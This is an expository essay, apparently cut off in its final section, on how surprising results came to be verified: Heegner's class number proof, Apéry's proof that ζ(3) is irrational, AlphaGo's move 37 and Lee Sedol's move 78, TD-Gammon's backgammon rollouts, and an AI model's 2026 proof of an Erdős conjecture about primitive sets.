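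In 1966 Alan Baker used a new result about logarithms to reduce the problem to a finite calculation. Stark found a different proof the same year and published it in 1967. Both proofs were accepted. Stark built what he needed from the Kronecker limit formula, which he could prove from scratch, so readers did not have to trust Weber. Stark's paper reaches the same equations as Heegner's, and Booher, in *Modular Curves and the Class Number One Problem*, calls the two proofs equivalent. Stark disagrees, and invites anyone who thinks so to read both papers. The disagreement seems to be about how much the method of reaching the equations matters, since Stark's proof uses modular functions only implicitly.

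Stark's success led others to return to Heegner's proof. Birch, whose German was not good, had to read Weber first, but by the end of 1967 he was satisfied that Heegner was right. Max Deuring, a German number theorist who had worked on the problem in the 1930s, published a repair in 1968, and Stark followed in 1969 with *On the "gap" in a theorem of Heegner*. The result is now often named after both men, as in *The Heegner–Stark theorem and Stark–Heegner points* (Caeiro and Darmon, 2025), which describes Stark's work as vindicating Heegner's approach and lists six later variants of it.

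### What the gap was

There were really two gaps, one that people talked about and one in the proof.

The rumour was that Heegner had relied on an unproved conjecture of Weber's. Weber had conjectured that for certain fields f(√−p) itself, and not only some power of it, belongs to the cubic number system attached to the coarser grid. Stark calls the claim that the class number proof depended on this "absolutely false". The argument above uses only the square of f. Heegner did use the conjecture in unrelated parts of his paper, so someone skimming it might easily have thought that everything depended on it. The conjecture was also true. Stark credits Birch with proving it, and Birch's *Weber's class invariants*, which re-examined Weber's results, appeared in 1969.

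The real omission concerned two functions that Heegner called α and β. He showed that their values satisfy

$$(\beta - 2\alpha^2)^2 = 2\alpha(\alpha^3+1),$$

which is the equation in X and Y again, with X = α and Y = β − 2α². He then asserted that α and β are whole numbers whenever the class number is 1. Patterson's review notes that he gave no proof, apparently because he thought it followed from the general theory, and that the functions are not at all easy to handle.

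The theorem depends on this claim. The equation has infinitely many fractional solutions, such as X = 1/23 and Y = 156/529, so if α could be a fraction, the table above would not exclude a tenth field. A reader who stopped here to ask for a justification therefore had a fair complaint.

But the repair is short. Birch, Deuring and Stark found that they did not need to analyse α and β as functions at all. In the notation used above, α is −a/2 and β is b/2. Once we know that t solves a cubic with whole-number coefficients, a and b are whole, and the condition linking them can be written

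$$a^4 = 4a^2b - 8a - 2b^2.$$

The right side is even, so a is even. Then every term except 2b² is divisible by 4, so b is even too. Hence α and β are whole numbers. This argument still relies on Weber's theorem about the square of f, for which Birch later gave a modern proof. Deuring's paper was eleven pages long and Stark's was twelve. A newcomer had to spend most of the effort learning Weber's theory well enough to see how little was missing.

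People may also have distrusted Weber's book more generally. Patterson infers this in a review because Stark and his successors avoided the more delicate results, and he notes that the early literature contained mistakes. This makes the suspicion reasonable, but Patterson's inference is weaker evidence than Schoeneberg's words or Stark's memory of what people said about the conjecture.

### An outsider's paper

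The role of Heegner's social position is much less certain. Goldfeld describes him as a high school teacher who was going around telling people he had solved the problem, and Birch says he had a low-grade job at a gymnasium, an academic secondary school, in East Berlin. Patterson, in *The life of Kurt Heegner*, calls him a private scholar and says that imaginative stories had circulated in the absence of facts. Patterson's account is probably the best of the three, because he reconstructed Heegner's life with two colleagues. He adds in his review that Heegner seems to have lived in considerable poverty after the war, worked for *Zentralblatt* for a few years in the late 1940s, and fell seriously ill around 1950, probably with a stroke.

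Patterson suggests that leading German mathematicians would "perhaps" have put more effort into the paper if its author had been an established figure. This is plausible, but it is a conjecture. Schoeneberg complained about the proofs, and the rumour Stark reports was about Weber's conjecture. Birch comes closest to mentioning status when he calls the style "amateurish and rather mystical" and says it was perhaps not surprising that nobody tried very hard to understand it. Old-fashioned terms and missing steps make a paper hard to read and also mark its author as an outsider, so we can't now tell whether the difficulty or the author's status put readers off.

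It is also unclear how many people could have checked the proof in 1952. Birch thinks nobody was left who knew Weber's book well enough. Patterson, in his review, instead holds responsible a small group of German mathematicians, including Deuring and Carl Ludwig Siegel, who all commented on Heegner's work only after 1966. Patterson's view seems more likely to me in Deuring's case, since Deuring published his repair within about two years of Stark's proof.

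An author's standing is a sensible guide to what to read, because famous problems attract many bad proofs and checking one can take months, as it did for Birch. But standing is evidence about authors in general, and it stops being useful once a reader has checked the steps. It can also protect mistakes, as when David Hilbert's authority kept his false conjecture about imaginary quadratic fields from being corrected for 14 years. Seniority doesn't explain why number theorists accepted Stark's proof either, since he had finished his doctorate only two years before he found it. He did have an advantage, because readers could check the foundations of his proof for themselves.

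### Why the right answer didn't help

Number theorists expected Heegner's conclusion. Gauss's list had stood since 1801, and a tenth field would have disproved the generalised Riemann hypothesis. Early in his work on the problem, Stark showed that the discriminant of a tenth field would have to exceed about 10 to the power of ten million in absolute value.

The correct list of nine fields in Heegner's paper was little evidence that his proof was valid, because anyone attempting the theorem knew which fields to end up with. An invalid proof was about as likely to end with that list as a valid one, so by Bayes' rule, seeing it should hardly have changed a reader's odds that the proof was valid. Under an outcome reward, Heegner's paper would have passed, but so would every failed attempt that ended with the same nine fields.

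The intermediate results were better evidence. In all six rows of the table, α and β are whole numbers, as Heegner said they would be. A sceptic in 1952 could have confirmed this from known values of j. A confused argument would be unlikely to produce an equation whose six solutions matched six known fields, right down to 640,320. The check could not settle what happens in a hypothetical tenth field, the only case in dispute, but it was a good reason to keep reading. Roger Apéry's 1978 proof about the number ζ(3), which won acceptance much faster, gave readers more to test by calculation.

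The same paper contains a theorem about *congruent numbers*, which are whole numbers that are the area of a right-angled triangle whose sides are whole numbers or fractions. Heegner proved that every prime that leaves remainder 5 when divided by 8 is congruent. Readers could test this with examples, such as the triangle with sides 3/2, 20/3 and 41/6, which has area 5. Birch says this part was clearly correct, yet mathematicians almost completely ignored it until he took it up in the late 1960s. Heegner's way of constructing solutions developed into what number theorists now call Heegner points. In 1983 Benedict Gross and Don Zagier used them to complete Goldfeld's method, which reduces the class number problem for every class number to a finite computation.

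## Apéry's proof that ζ(3) is irrational, 1978

In June 1978 Roger Apéry, a 61-year-old mathematician from Caen, told a number theory conference in Marseille that he had proved that the number ζ(3) is irrational. Most of his audience did not believe him, and some laughed. Other mathematicians completed and confirmed his proof within about two months, whereas it took seventeen years for Heegner's to be accepted.

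The number is

$$\zeta(3) = 1 + \frac{1}{2^3} + \frac{1}{3^3} + \frac{1}{4^3} + \cdots = 1.2020569\ldots$$

and *irrational* means that no fraction of whole numbers equals it. In the eighteenth century Leonhard Euler worked out the corresponding sums for even powers. The squares add up to π²/6, and every other even power gives a fraction times a power of π. Later mathematicians used this to show that all these sums are irrational. Euler found no such formula for the cubes, and neither did anyone after him. Most mathematicians expected ζ(3) to be irrational, as almost all numbers are, but they had no way to prove it.

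### Fractions that come too close

Two different fractions with denominators q and s are at least 1/(qs) apart, because their difference is a non-zero whole number divided by qs. So if ζ(3) is extremely close, but not equal, to a fraction with a small denominator, then any fraction equal to ζ(3) must have a large denominator. Infinitely many such approximations can rule out every denominator. According to Quanta Magazine's *Rational or Not?*, the approximations must approach ζ(3) quickly compared with the growth of their denominators, and the fractions produced by adding more and more terms of the sum for ζ(3) don't.

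Apéry's fractions do. They come from a recurrence, a rule that computes each term of a sequence from the two before it. Beukers (2003), in *Consequences of Apéry's work on ζ(3)*, writes it as

$$(n+1)^3u_{n+1} = (34n^3+51n^2+27n+5)\,u_n - n^3u_{n-1}.$$

The sequence a starts with 1 and 5, and the sequence b starts with 0 and 6. For n = 1 the bracket equals 117, so 8a₂ = 117 × 5 − 1 = 584, which gives a₂ = 73. Similarly, 8b₂ = 117 × 6 − 0 = 702, so b₂ = 351/4. Dividing each term of b by the corresponding term of a gives the approximations to ζ(3).

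| n | aₙ | bₙ | bₙ/aₙ | Decimal value | Denominators ruled out for ζ(3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 6 | 6/5 | 1.2 | up to 97 |
| 2 | 73 | 351/4 | 351/292 | 1.2020548 | up to 1,624 |
| 3 | 1,445 | 62,531/36 | 62,531/52,020 | 1.2020569012 | up to 9,769 |

The third fraction differs from ζ(3) by two billionths. The original sum takes about 16,000 terms to get that close, and by then its denominator has thousands of digits.

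To rule out every denominator for ζ(3) at once, Apéry had to control both the size of the error and the denominators of the bₙ. If ℓₙ is the least common multiple of 1, 2, …, n, then aₙ and 2ℓₙ³bₙ are integers. The difference aₙζ(3) − bₙ is always positive and smaller than (√2 − 1)⁴ⁿ, which shrinks by a factor of about 34 each time n increases by 1.

Suppose ζ(3) were a fraction p/q. Multiplying aₙζ(3) − bₙ by 2qℓₙ³ would clear the denominators and leave a positive whole number. But ℓₙ grows roughly like eⁿ, so ℓₙ³ grows by a factor of only about 20 per step. The product therefore shrinks roughly like (20/34)ⁿ and eventually falls below 1. This is impossible for a positive whole number, so ζ(3) is irrational.

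### The lecture

In *A Proof that Euler Missed*, first printed in 1979, the number theorist Alfred van der Poorten (1997) recalls that scepticism was widespread before Apéry spoke and that the lecture turned it into "rank disbelief". People who listened casually or didn't know French seemed to hear only "a sequence of unlikely assertions". According to Quanta Magazine, many came expecting a hoax because Apéry had a reputation as a provocateur. When someone asked where his formulas came from, he replied that they grew in his garden. Such stories are often embellished over time, but Beukers, who attended as a young researcher, also remembers the lecture ending in "utter confusion".

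Part of the trouble was that Apéry seemed to divide by zero. He started from an identity that turns 1/x into a series,

$$\frac1x = \frac{1}{x+c_1} + \frac{c_1}{(x+c_1)(x+c_2)} + \frac{c_1c_2}{(x+c_1)(x+c_2)(x+c_3)} + \cdots,$$

which is valid as long as what remains after k terms shrinks to nothing. He then set x = n² and made c₁, c₂, c₃ and so on equal to −1, −4, −9 and so on. For n = 2 this gives

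$$\frac14 = \frac13 - \frac{1}{3\times 0} + \cdots,$$

and every later term has a zero in its denominator too. Batut and Mendes France (1980), in *A propos de l'irrationalité de ∑ 1/n³*, call the equation scandalous and say that Apéry carried on calculating cheerfully.

A listener was right to object to that line as written, but it is easy to repair. Reyssat (1979), in *Irrationalité de ζ(3) selon Apéry*, stops the series before the first zero and keeps the remainder. For n = 2 that gives 1/4 = 1/3 − 1/12, and for n = 3 it gives 1/9 = 1/8 − 1/40 + 1/90, both of which are true. Dividing each of these equations by n, adding them up for all n and rearranging leads to

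$$\zeta(3) = \frac52\left(\frac{1}{1^3\cdot 2} - \frac{1}{2^3\cdot 6} + \frac{1}{3^3\cdot 20} - \frac{1}{4^3\cdot 70} + \cdots\right),$$

where 2, 6, 20 and 70 are the middle numbers in every second row of Pascal's triangle. This series converges much faster than the original sum, though not fast enough to prove irrationality, so Apéry had to speed it up further to reach the fractions in the table.

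The recurrence looked no more believable. Each step divides by (n + 1)³, so a sequence that starts with 1 and 5 should produce fractions almost immediately. Apéry asserted that every term is a whole number. The philosopher Van Bendegem (1988), in *Non-Formal Properties of Real Mathematical Proofs*, uses this as his example of what mathematicians meant when they called the proof weird, since nothing in the rule suggests why the divisions should be exact.

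Van Bendegem also thinks the audience distrusted the proof because its methods were old. If many excellent mathematicians have failed to solve a problem with certain tools, it is reasonable to guess that those tools won't solve it, and Euler had failed to solve this one. Van Bendegem argues that the audience treated this guess as a virtual certainty. He also mentions Apéry's age and informal presentation. The explanation is plausible, but it draws partly on a magazine article by Mendes France, who joked that he had not been at the scene.

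If Van Bendegem is right, Apéry's techniques were more familiar to his audience than Weber's theory was to Heegner's readers. Any number theorist could follow a recurrence or add up a series, but they didn't recognise Apéry's particular formulas, and he would not tell them how he had found them.

### What a calculator could settle

Apéry's formulas could be tested without knowing where they came from. Scientific American's *Mysterious Constant That Makes Mathematicians Despair* reports that someone in the room with an electronic calculator wrote a short program and found that Apéry's equation for ζ(3) was correct, which won back the audience's attention. The article doesn't name this person or a witness, so the story may not be exactly what happened. But the test was certainly feasible, because the first ten terms of the fast series come within three billionths of ζ(3).

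The recurrence is just as easy to test. The terms after 73 are 1,445, 33,001 and 819,005, so the divisions by 8, 27, 64 and 125 all leave no remainder. If the remainders were random, all four would be zero about once in 1.7 million tries. After a few minutes of arithmetic, a listener who had put the odds at a thousand to one against Apéry's claim about whole numbers would have had good reason to think it was probably true.

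These tests were informative because a mistaken or fraudulent formula would almost certainly have failed them. Nearly everyone already expected ζ(3) to be irrational, so the conclusion was no more help in judging the proof than Heegner's list of nine fields had been. IMPA, a Brazilian mathematics institute, notes that a single false formula among Apéry's surprising intermediate steps would have invalidated the whole proof. The proof was therefore fragile, but doubters also had many easy chances to refute it.

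Anyone could compute Apéry's sequences as far as they liked, but readers could test Heegner's intermediate results only on the known fields. Apéry also spoke to a room of number theorists, and at least one of them, Henri Cohen, left convinced that he was right and began to fill in the details. Heegner had nobody like that in 1952, so the calculations can't fully explain why Apéry's proof was confirmed in two months and Heegner's in seventeen years.

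A calculator could not finish the proof, because the formulas had to be proved for every n. Two numbers that agree to a hundred decimal places may differ at the next one, and a recurrence that works for the first thousand terms may fail later. Computing digits also can't show that a number is irrational, because a fraction with a large enough denominator will always match however many digits have been computed.

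### Supplying the missing identity

The hardest gap concerned two descriptions of the same sequences. Besides the recurrence, Apéry gave explicit formulas. The one for a is

$$a_n = \sum_{k=0}^{n}\binom{n}{k}^2\binom{n+k}{k}^2,$$

where the brackets are binomial coefficients, the entries of Pascal's triangle. For n = 2 the three terms are 1, 36 and 36, which add up to 73. This formula makes it obvious that aₙ is whole. A longer one for bₙ makes it possible to control the denominators and to show that bₙ/aₙ approaches ζ(3). But the formulas don't readily show how fast it does so, while the recurrence gives the speed and says little about the denominators. The proof needs both, so it needs a reason why they agree.

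Cohen and van der Poorten worked on this with the help of Don Zagier. Reyssat, who describes the completed proof in six steps, calls the recurrence the main and most mysterious one and credits Zagier with the idea for proving it. Write λₙ,ₖ for the kth term in the formula for aₙ, and define

$$U_{n,k} = 4(2n+1)\left(k(2k+1)-(2n+1)^2\right)\lambda_{n,k}.$$

Then

$$U_{n,k}-U_{n,k-1} = n^3\lambda_{n-1,k} - P(n)\,\lambda_{n,k} + (n+1)^3\lambda_{n+1,k},$$

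where P(n) is the bracket in Apéry's recurrence. If we add this up over all k, everything on the left cancels, because each U appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. On the right, the λs add up to terms of the sequence a, which leaves exactly Apéry's recurrence. For n = 1, for instance, the right side is −108, −180 and 288 when k is 0, 1 and 2. These add up to zero, which says that 8a₂ − 117a₁ + a₀ = 0. A similar but messier calculation deals with b.

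Finding U took ingenuity, but a reader can check it with algebra alone by dividing the second equation by λₙ,ₖ, multiplying out, and comparing the two sides. This calculation proves that the recurrence holds for every n, which the numerical tests had only made believable. The reader can be certain of the result without knowing how Zagier thought of U.

When Cohen presented the completed proof at a later conference in Helsinki, someone sourly called it "A victory for the French peasant". The number theorist Nick Katz objected that it was marvellous, and something Euler could have done. Batut and Mendes France divide the credit fairly. They say Apéry discovered the proof, because he described all its stages, but did not want to write out the details, and they consider the work of those who did no less remarkable. A listener in Marseille could therefore reasonably complain that the recurrence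 lacked a proof, but anyone who concluded that it was nonsense was wrong and could have found that out the same afternoon.

### Later proofs

By October 1978 Beukers had a second proof that avoided the recurrence. He wrote down a triple integral of a positive function, so the integral is positive. He showed that it equals (Aₙ + Bₙζ(3))/ℓₙ³ for some integers Aₙ and Bₙ, and that it is smaller than ζ(3)(√2 − 1)⁴ⁿ. The contradiction follows as before. *Tweaking the Beukers Integrals In Search of More Miraculous Irrationality Proofs* (2021) says that most people had found Apéry's proof ad hoc and too complicated, and that they found this one refreshing. The two proofs are closely related, though. According to *A simplification of Apéry's proof of the irrationality of ζ(3)* (2012), the many later proofs all construct the same two sequences as Apéry's, by vastly different methods.

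Computers can now do the part of the proof that Apéry's audience could not. In *A Formal Proof of the Irrationality of ζ(3)*, Mahboubi and Sibut-Pinote (2019) used computer algebra to find the recurrence and the auxiliary sequences, then checked the whole proof in Coq, a program that verifies each logical step.

Mathematicians took much longer to understand why the formulas work than to confirm them. The number theorist Wadim Zudilin, quoted in Quanta Magazine, said everyone expected proofs for all the other zeta values within a year or two. But nobody really knew where Apéry's formulas had come from, so nobody could adapt them, and mathematicians came to see the proof as an isolated miracle. Beukers wrote in 2003 that every attempt to generalise his simpler version had failed to give an interesting new result. More than four decades after the lecture, Frank Calegari, Vesselin Dimitrov and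 Yunqing Tang extended Apéry's approach into a broader method and used it to prove the irrationality of 1 − 1/2² + 1/4² − 1/5² + ⋯, a sum that mathematicians had studied for about two hundred years.

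## Game moves that experts misjudged: AlphaGo's move 37 and Lee Sedol's move 78

Go players can test a strange move by playing on, much as Apéry's listeners could test his formulas with a calculator. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the Google company DeepMind, won four of five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, a South Korean who had won 18 international titles. Two moves from the match became famous. Commentators doubted AlphaGo's move 37 in game two, but a later, stronger program would have played it too. Lee's move 78 won him game four and became known as the "divine move", but it probably fails against the right reply.

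### A shoulder hit on the fifth line

Go players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. Ground near the edge takes the fewest stones to enclose, so players learn to put most of their early stones on the third line, which secures ground along the edge, or on the fourth, which gives more reach towards the centre.

A *shoulder hit* is a stone placed diagonally beside an enemy stone, on the side facing the centre. It presses the enemy stone towards the edge, giving the defender territory there and the attacker strength in the centre. This is often a good trade against a stone on the third line. But Lee's stone was on the fourth line and AlphaGo hit it from the fifth, which offered Lee more territory along the edge than players thought the central strength was worth. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, says in *AI Finds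 A Way* (2026) that the move broke all the conventions of Go.

The English-language commentators were more puzzled by move 37 than critical of it. Michael Redmond, a professional of the highest rank, called it very surprising, and his co-host, Chris Garlock, said he had thought it was a mistake. Garlock may have meant a mistake in relaying the move, since Google Arts & Culture's *The story of AlphaGo* describes a commentator checking his screens for such an error. Neither could say whether the move was good, so the popular story that experts declared it a blunder is overstated.

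Fan Hui, the European champion, also found the move odd at first. After about ten seconds he saw how it worked with the 18 black stones already on the board, and after the game he called it beautiful. But he had lost to AlphaGo 5–0 the previous October and then spent five months playing against it as an adviser to its developers, so he knew its style better than Redmond did. In a written commentary quoted in the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), he says that a human would never dare play the move because it is too difficult to estimate, which would make it difficult as well as unfamiliar.

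Lee took nearly 15 minutes to answer. According to Fan Hui, he had already gone out to smoke, contrary to the common story that shock drove him from the room. He resigned after 211 moves. His defeat doesn't show that move 37 was good, because many other moves contributed to it. An Younggil, another professional, thought the lead changed several times before the endgame.

### What "one in ten thousand" measured

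After the match, Google wrote that move 37 had a 1 in 10,000 chance "of being played by a human". Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* web page shortens this to a chance "of being used", which makes the move sound unlikely to win. The figure estimates only how often a human would choose the move.

It probably came from AlphaGo's *policy network*. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes the version that beat Fan Hui. That version's policy network was trained only to predict a human player's next move, using about 30 million positions from games between strong players on an online server, and it was right 57% of the time. The version that played Lee used a similar approach.

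The network's estimate that a human would play move 37, one in 10,000, is low even for a bad move. About 325 points on the board were empty, so someone playing at random would have picked this one about 30 times as often. Strong players would avoid it because of what they had learned. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023) found that by move 21, 99% of games no longer match any earlier game, so nobody can check the estimate by counting how often humans played the move in this position. The network was extrapolating from similar positions.

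### How AlphaGo could play it anyway

AlphaGo also had a *value network*, which estimates who will win from a given position. DeepMind trained it on the final results of about 30 million games that AlphaGo's networks had played against themselves. To choose a move, AlphaGo combines the two networks in a long series of simulations:

1. From the current position, it follows the move with the highest score, then the highest-scoring reply, and so on until it reaches a position it has not yet examined.
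2. The policy network gives each legal move in the new position a *prior*, which is the estimated chance that a human would play it.
3. AlphaGo evaluates the new position in two ways and averages them. One is the value network's estimate. The other is the result of finishing the game with fast, crude moves.
4. It uses this value to update the average for every move along the path.

The score of a move *a* is

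$$Q(a) + 5\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+N(a)}.$$

Q(a) is the move's average value so far, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. P(a) is its prior, N(a) is the number of simulations that have tried it, and N is the total for all moves in that position. The second term is a bonus for moves that humans tend to play and for moves the search has rarely tried. An untried move's bonus grows with √N, so the search eventually tries it. When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move it has tried most often.

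Suppose there are only two moves. The familiar move A is always worth 0.10, a 55% chance of winning, and the unfamiliar move B is worth 0.20, or 60%. Until B is tried, its value counts as 0. If B's prior is 0.1%, A gets roughly the first 1,860 simulations. By then B's bonus has grown to 0.216, which just exceeds A's value of 0.10 plus its remaining bonus of 0.116. The search tries B, finds it better and gradually shifts towards it. A search that stopped after 5,000 simulations would still play A, but after about 10,000, B has had more tries than A.

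| Prior of B | Simulations before B's first try | Simulations before B leads |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 120 | about 9,600 |
| 0.1% | about 1,860 | about 10,000 |
| 0.01% | about 58,000 | about 117,000 |

The low prior delays B but doesn't exclude it. Long delays mattered less for AlphaGo because the large version that beat Fan Hui ran on 1,202 processors. AlphaGo also softened its priors by raising each to the power 0.67 and rescaling, which reduces a 5,000-to-1 ratio to about 300 to 1.

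The blog post *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* infers that the move must have had a very high value to overcome its low prior. That may be true, but a very high value isn't necessary. In the example, B wins with an advantage of only five percentage points, given enough simulations. When Fan Hui examined DeepMind's data after the match, he found that AlphaGo had not been considering move 37 a few moves earlier and had turned to it only after Lee's move 36. Part of the reason is that move 37 was a shoulder hit against the stone Lee had just played.

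AlphaGo played better with priors from a policy network trained on human games than with priors from a stronger network that had improved by self-play. The stronger network beat the human-trained one in over 80% of their games. Silver and colleagues suggest that the human-trained network's priors worked better because humans consider a varied set of promising moves, while the stronger network concentrates on a single best one.

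### Lee Sedol's wedge

Lee lost the first three games and was losing the fourth when he played move 78, a *wedge* between two black stones near the centre. At that point AlphaGo estimated its chance of winning at about 70%. Gu Li, a leading Chinese professional, called the wedge a divine move and said he had not foreseen it. AlphaGo answered badly, and its estimate fell sharply a few moves later. After a run of poor moves, it eventually resigned.

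Google also puts the chance that a human would play the wedge at 1 in 10,000. This time the low prior hurt AlphaGo, which judges its own moves by averaging over the replies it has simulated. In apetresc's forum thread *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo* (2016), the British amateur Uberdude points out that few simulations would have included the wedge before Lee played it. Every simulation goes through the current position, but the simulations are then divided among the positions several moves ahead, so a reply that needs 58,000 simulations before its first try may never be tried there.

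*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) attributes the failure to a search designed to prune irrelevant lines. The search DeepMind published doesn't prune any legal move, but when time is limited, searching a move too little can have the same effect.

This explains why the wedge came as a surprise better than it explains AlphaGo's bad reply. Once the stone was on the board, the move's prior no longer mattered, and AlphaGo could use its thinking time to consider replies. *Reward Reports* also says the move was so unlike earlier game situations that AlphaGo misjudged its significance, which seems a better explanation of the bad reply.

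### What stronger programs make of the two moves

In AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), an analysis by KataGo, a strong program that learned by playing itself, shows that it would have made one other exchange first and then played move 37. *Derived metrics for the game of Go* (2020) lists win rates between 55.66% and 58.01% for that turn, which suggest a good move in a fairly close game. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, probably overrated the move when he called it the critical one that helped AlphaGo win.

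Lee's wedge at move 78 fares worse under analysis than AlphaGo's move 37. Uberdude reported in the same thread that two professionals commentating for the American Go Association on the day of the game could not make the wedge work if Black answered correctly. Amateurs who analyzed it later gave the correct answer as a threat to capture the stone from below.

Leela Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaGo's successor, provides less reliable evidence. In an amateur's test, its search never tried the wedge in about five million simulations. When the tester played the wedge anyway, Leela Zero gave the same weak first reply as AlphaGo. Two copies of the program then played out the game, and Black still won despite that reply.

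Lee was still right to play the wedge. If no move could have saved him against perfect play, his best hope was to set a problem that AlphaGo would get wrong. But the final result encouraged a wrongful acceptance, in which people took his win as proof that the wedge was sound.

### Backgammon and the rollout

In the early 1990s, a backgammon program overturned a settled expert opinion. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes how Tesauro's program learned by playing against itself, with no expert marking the moves. A neural network predicts the result from each position. After each move, the program adjusts the network to bring its earlier predictions closer to the new one, and at the end of the game it adjusts them towards the actual result.

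Tesauro's earlier program, Neurogammon, had learned from recorded expert games. TD-Gammon started with no knowledge of strategy, matched Neurogammon after 200,000 games, and overtook it once Tesauro added hand-made features. A later version lost a 40-game session to Bill Robertie, a former world champion, by one point.

For 30 years, nearly all backgammon experts had "slotted" with an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1, moving a single piece from their 6 point to their 5 point. The opponent may well hit the exposed piece and send it back to the start, but if they miss, the player can quickly build a strong position. TD-Gammon rated splitting the two pieces furthest back as the better play.

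In 1992 Robertie published a *rollout* by TD-Gammon that favoured the split. A rollout plays each candidate position to the end thousands of times with different dice and compares the average results. A few top players tried the split in tournaments and did well, and by 1995 slotting had almost vanished from tournament play.

Tesauro's other example is a single move from the final match of the 1988 World Cup. Joe Sylvester, then the highest-rated player in the world, rolled 4-4 and made the obvious play. Three world-class commentators, including Robertie, approved. TD-Gammon would have used half the roll to advance two pieces from the back, a play that traditional players would have rejected. In TD-Gammon's rollout, this play scored nearly a tenth of a point better than Sylvester's.

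One game isn't enough to detect such a small difference. If results vary by about a point around their average, the gap between two single games is uncertain by about 1.4 points. With 5,000 games for each play, the uncertainty falls to about 0.02 points.

TD-Gammon played both sides in its own rollouts, so the results could repeat its mistakes in judging positions. Tesauro replies that even rollouts by weaker programs had proved reliable for most ordinary positions, though less so for decisions about doubling the stakes. The tournament successes of players who switched to the split are more independent evidence, but they come from far fewer games.

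### What expert approval alone would have taught

These corrections were possible because a game ends and its rules decide who won, whether or not anyone understands the winning moves. Players can also replay a position to test a judgment about a single move, but a reliable test takes many games between players good enough to find the strongest replies. By contrast, a search over reasoning steps often has only a model's score for each step.

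In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues at DeepMind describe AlphaGo Zero, which learned entirely from self-play. They also trained a network of the same design to predict expert moves. It predicted them better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of starting to learn. After three days, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee. It had rediscovered standard corner sequences and come to prefer variations that professionals did not know, which a player that only imitated experts would have had no reason to play.

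Imitation isn't quite the same as approval, since an expert may approve of a move he would never have played, as Fan Hui did with move 37. But Fan Hui needed a few seconds to approve of it, as well as months of earlier practice against AlphaGo. If DeepMind had asked Redmond to label move 37 when AlphaGo played it, he would probably have marked it neutral at best.

AlphaGo Zero also corrects its own priors by training its network, after each search, to match the share of simulations that each move received. In the earlier example, move B has a prior of 0.1% but receives about 65% of the first 20,000 simulations, so training pushes its prior towards 65%. *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles* (2025) uses this kind of gap between a move's prior and its share after the search to find counter-intuitive chess moves. It separately measures how much a deep search changes the result of a shallow one,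 which is closer to difficulty than to unfamiliarity.

The correction works only if the search tries the move. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations per move in training, and the search would need about 1,860 to try B for the first time. Such programs therefore add random noise during training, so that they sometimes try moves they would otherwise neglect. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) notes that Leela Chess Zero drops the noise in actual play.

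The study of novelty in Go found that human players' decisions also improved after superhuman programs appeared, even well after move 20, when players could no longer be repeating memorised openings. They could learn from these programs because the programs had played moves that experts would have avoided. A program trained only to play moves that experts approved of would hardly ever have played move 37 or split its back pieces, and there would have been few games from which experts could learn that they were wrong.

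## An AI proof by an unexpected route: Erdős problem 1196, 2026

Unlike a game of Go, a proof has no final score, so someone has to check its steps. In April 2026 GPT-5.4 Pro, an OpenAI model available to ChatGPT subscribers, proved a conjecture about whole numbers that Paul Erdős, András Sárközy and Endre Szemerédi made in 1966. It used a method that specialists had not tried on the problem, and within about two weeks they had accepted the proof and shortened it.

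### Sets in which no number divides another

A set of whole numbers above 1 is *primitive* if no number in it divides another. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* gives the example {2, 5, 9, 21}. Adding 4 would spoil it, because 2 divides 4. Erdős gave every primitive set A a score,

$$f(A) = \sum_{a\in A}\frac{1}{a\log a},$$

where log is the natural logarithm. The four numbers above contribute 0.72, 0.12, 0.05 and 0.02, for a total of 0.91. In 1935 Erdős proved that the scores of all primitive sets stay below some fixed ceiling. Lichtman (2022), in *A proof of the Erdős primitive set conjecture*, showed that the set of all primes has the highest score, which is about 1.64.

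Problem 1196 asks how large the score can be if every number in the set is at least x. The conjecture was that the score can exceed 1 only by an amount that shrinks to zero as x grows. The limit can't be lower than 1, because the numbers with exactly k prime factors form a primitive set whose smallest member is 2ᵏ, and the scores of these sets approach 1 as k increases. Before 2026, the best proven limit was Lichtman's, about 1.399.

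### The older route, by the largest prime

In his 1935 argument, Erdős gave each member a of the set its own family of multiples, made by multiplying a by any number whose prime factors are all at least P(a), the largest prime factor of a. For a = 6, P(a) is 3, so the family contains 6, 18, 30, 42 and so on, but not 12, which is 6 × 2.

Two families never overlap. If we list the primes of any number in a's family in increasing order, the list begins with the primes of a. If two members of the set both began the same list, the shorter one would divide the longer. The families' shares of all whole numbers therefore add up to at most 1. For large P(a), each share is about

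$$\frac{e^{-\gamma}}{a\log P(a)},$$

where γ is about 0.577. Since P(a) is at most a, this is at least $e^{-\gamma}/(a\log a)$, so the score is at most about $e^{\gamma}$, or 1.78.

*Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) explains why this argument cannot be sharpened to give 1. The argument works for any set in which no member's list of primes is the start of another member's list. The set {3, 6} qualifies, although 3 divides 6, because the list for 6 starts with 2. For this wider class of sets, 1.78 cannot be improved, so a proof of the conjecture has to use more of the definition of "primitive".

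Lichtman got down to 1.399 by also using the second-largest prime. He wrote in the discussion of *Erdős Problem #1196*, on the mathematician Thomas Bloom's website of Erdős's problems, that he had long wanted to continue to the third-largest prime, the fourth-largest and so on. But using k primes led to an optimisation problem with a k-dimensional integral, which looked very complicated.

### A random path down to 1

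GPT-5.4 Pro used the *von Mangoldt function* Λ, a standard tool in the study of primes. Λ(q) is log p if q is a positive power of a prime p, and zero otherwise. Its values over the divisors of n add up to log n. For 12, the divisors with nonzero values are 2, 3 and 4, and log 2 + log 3 + log 2 = log 12.

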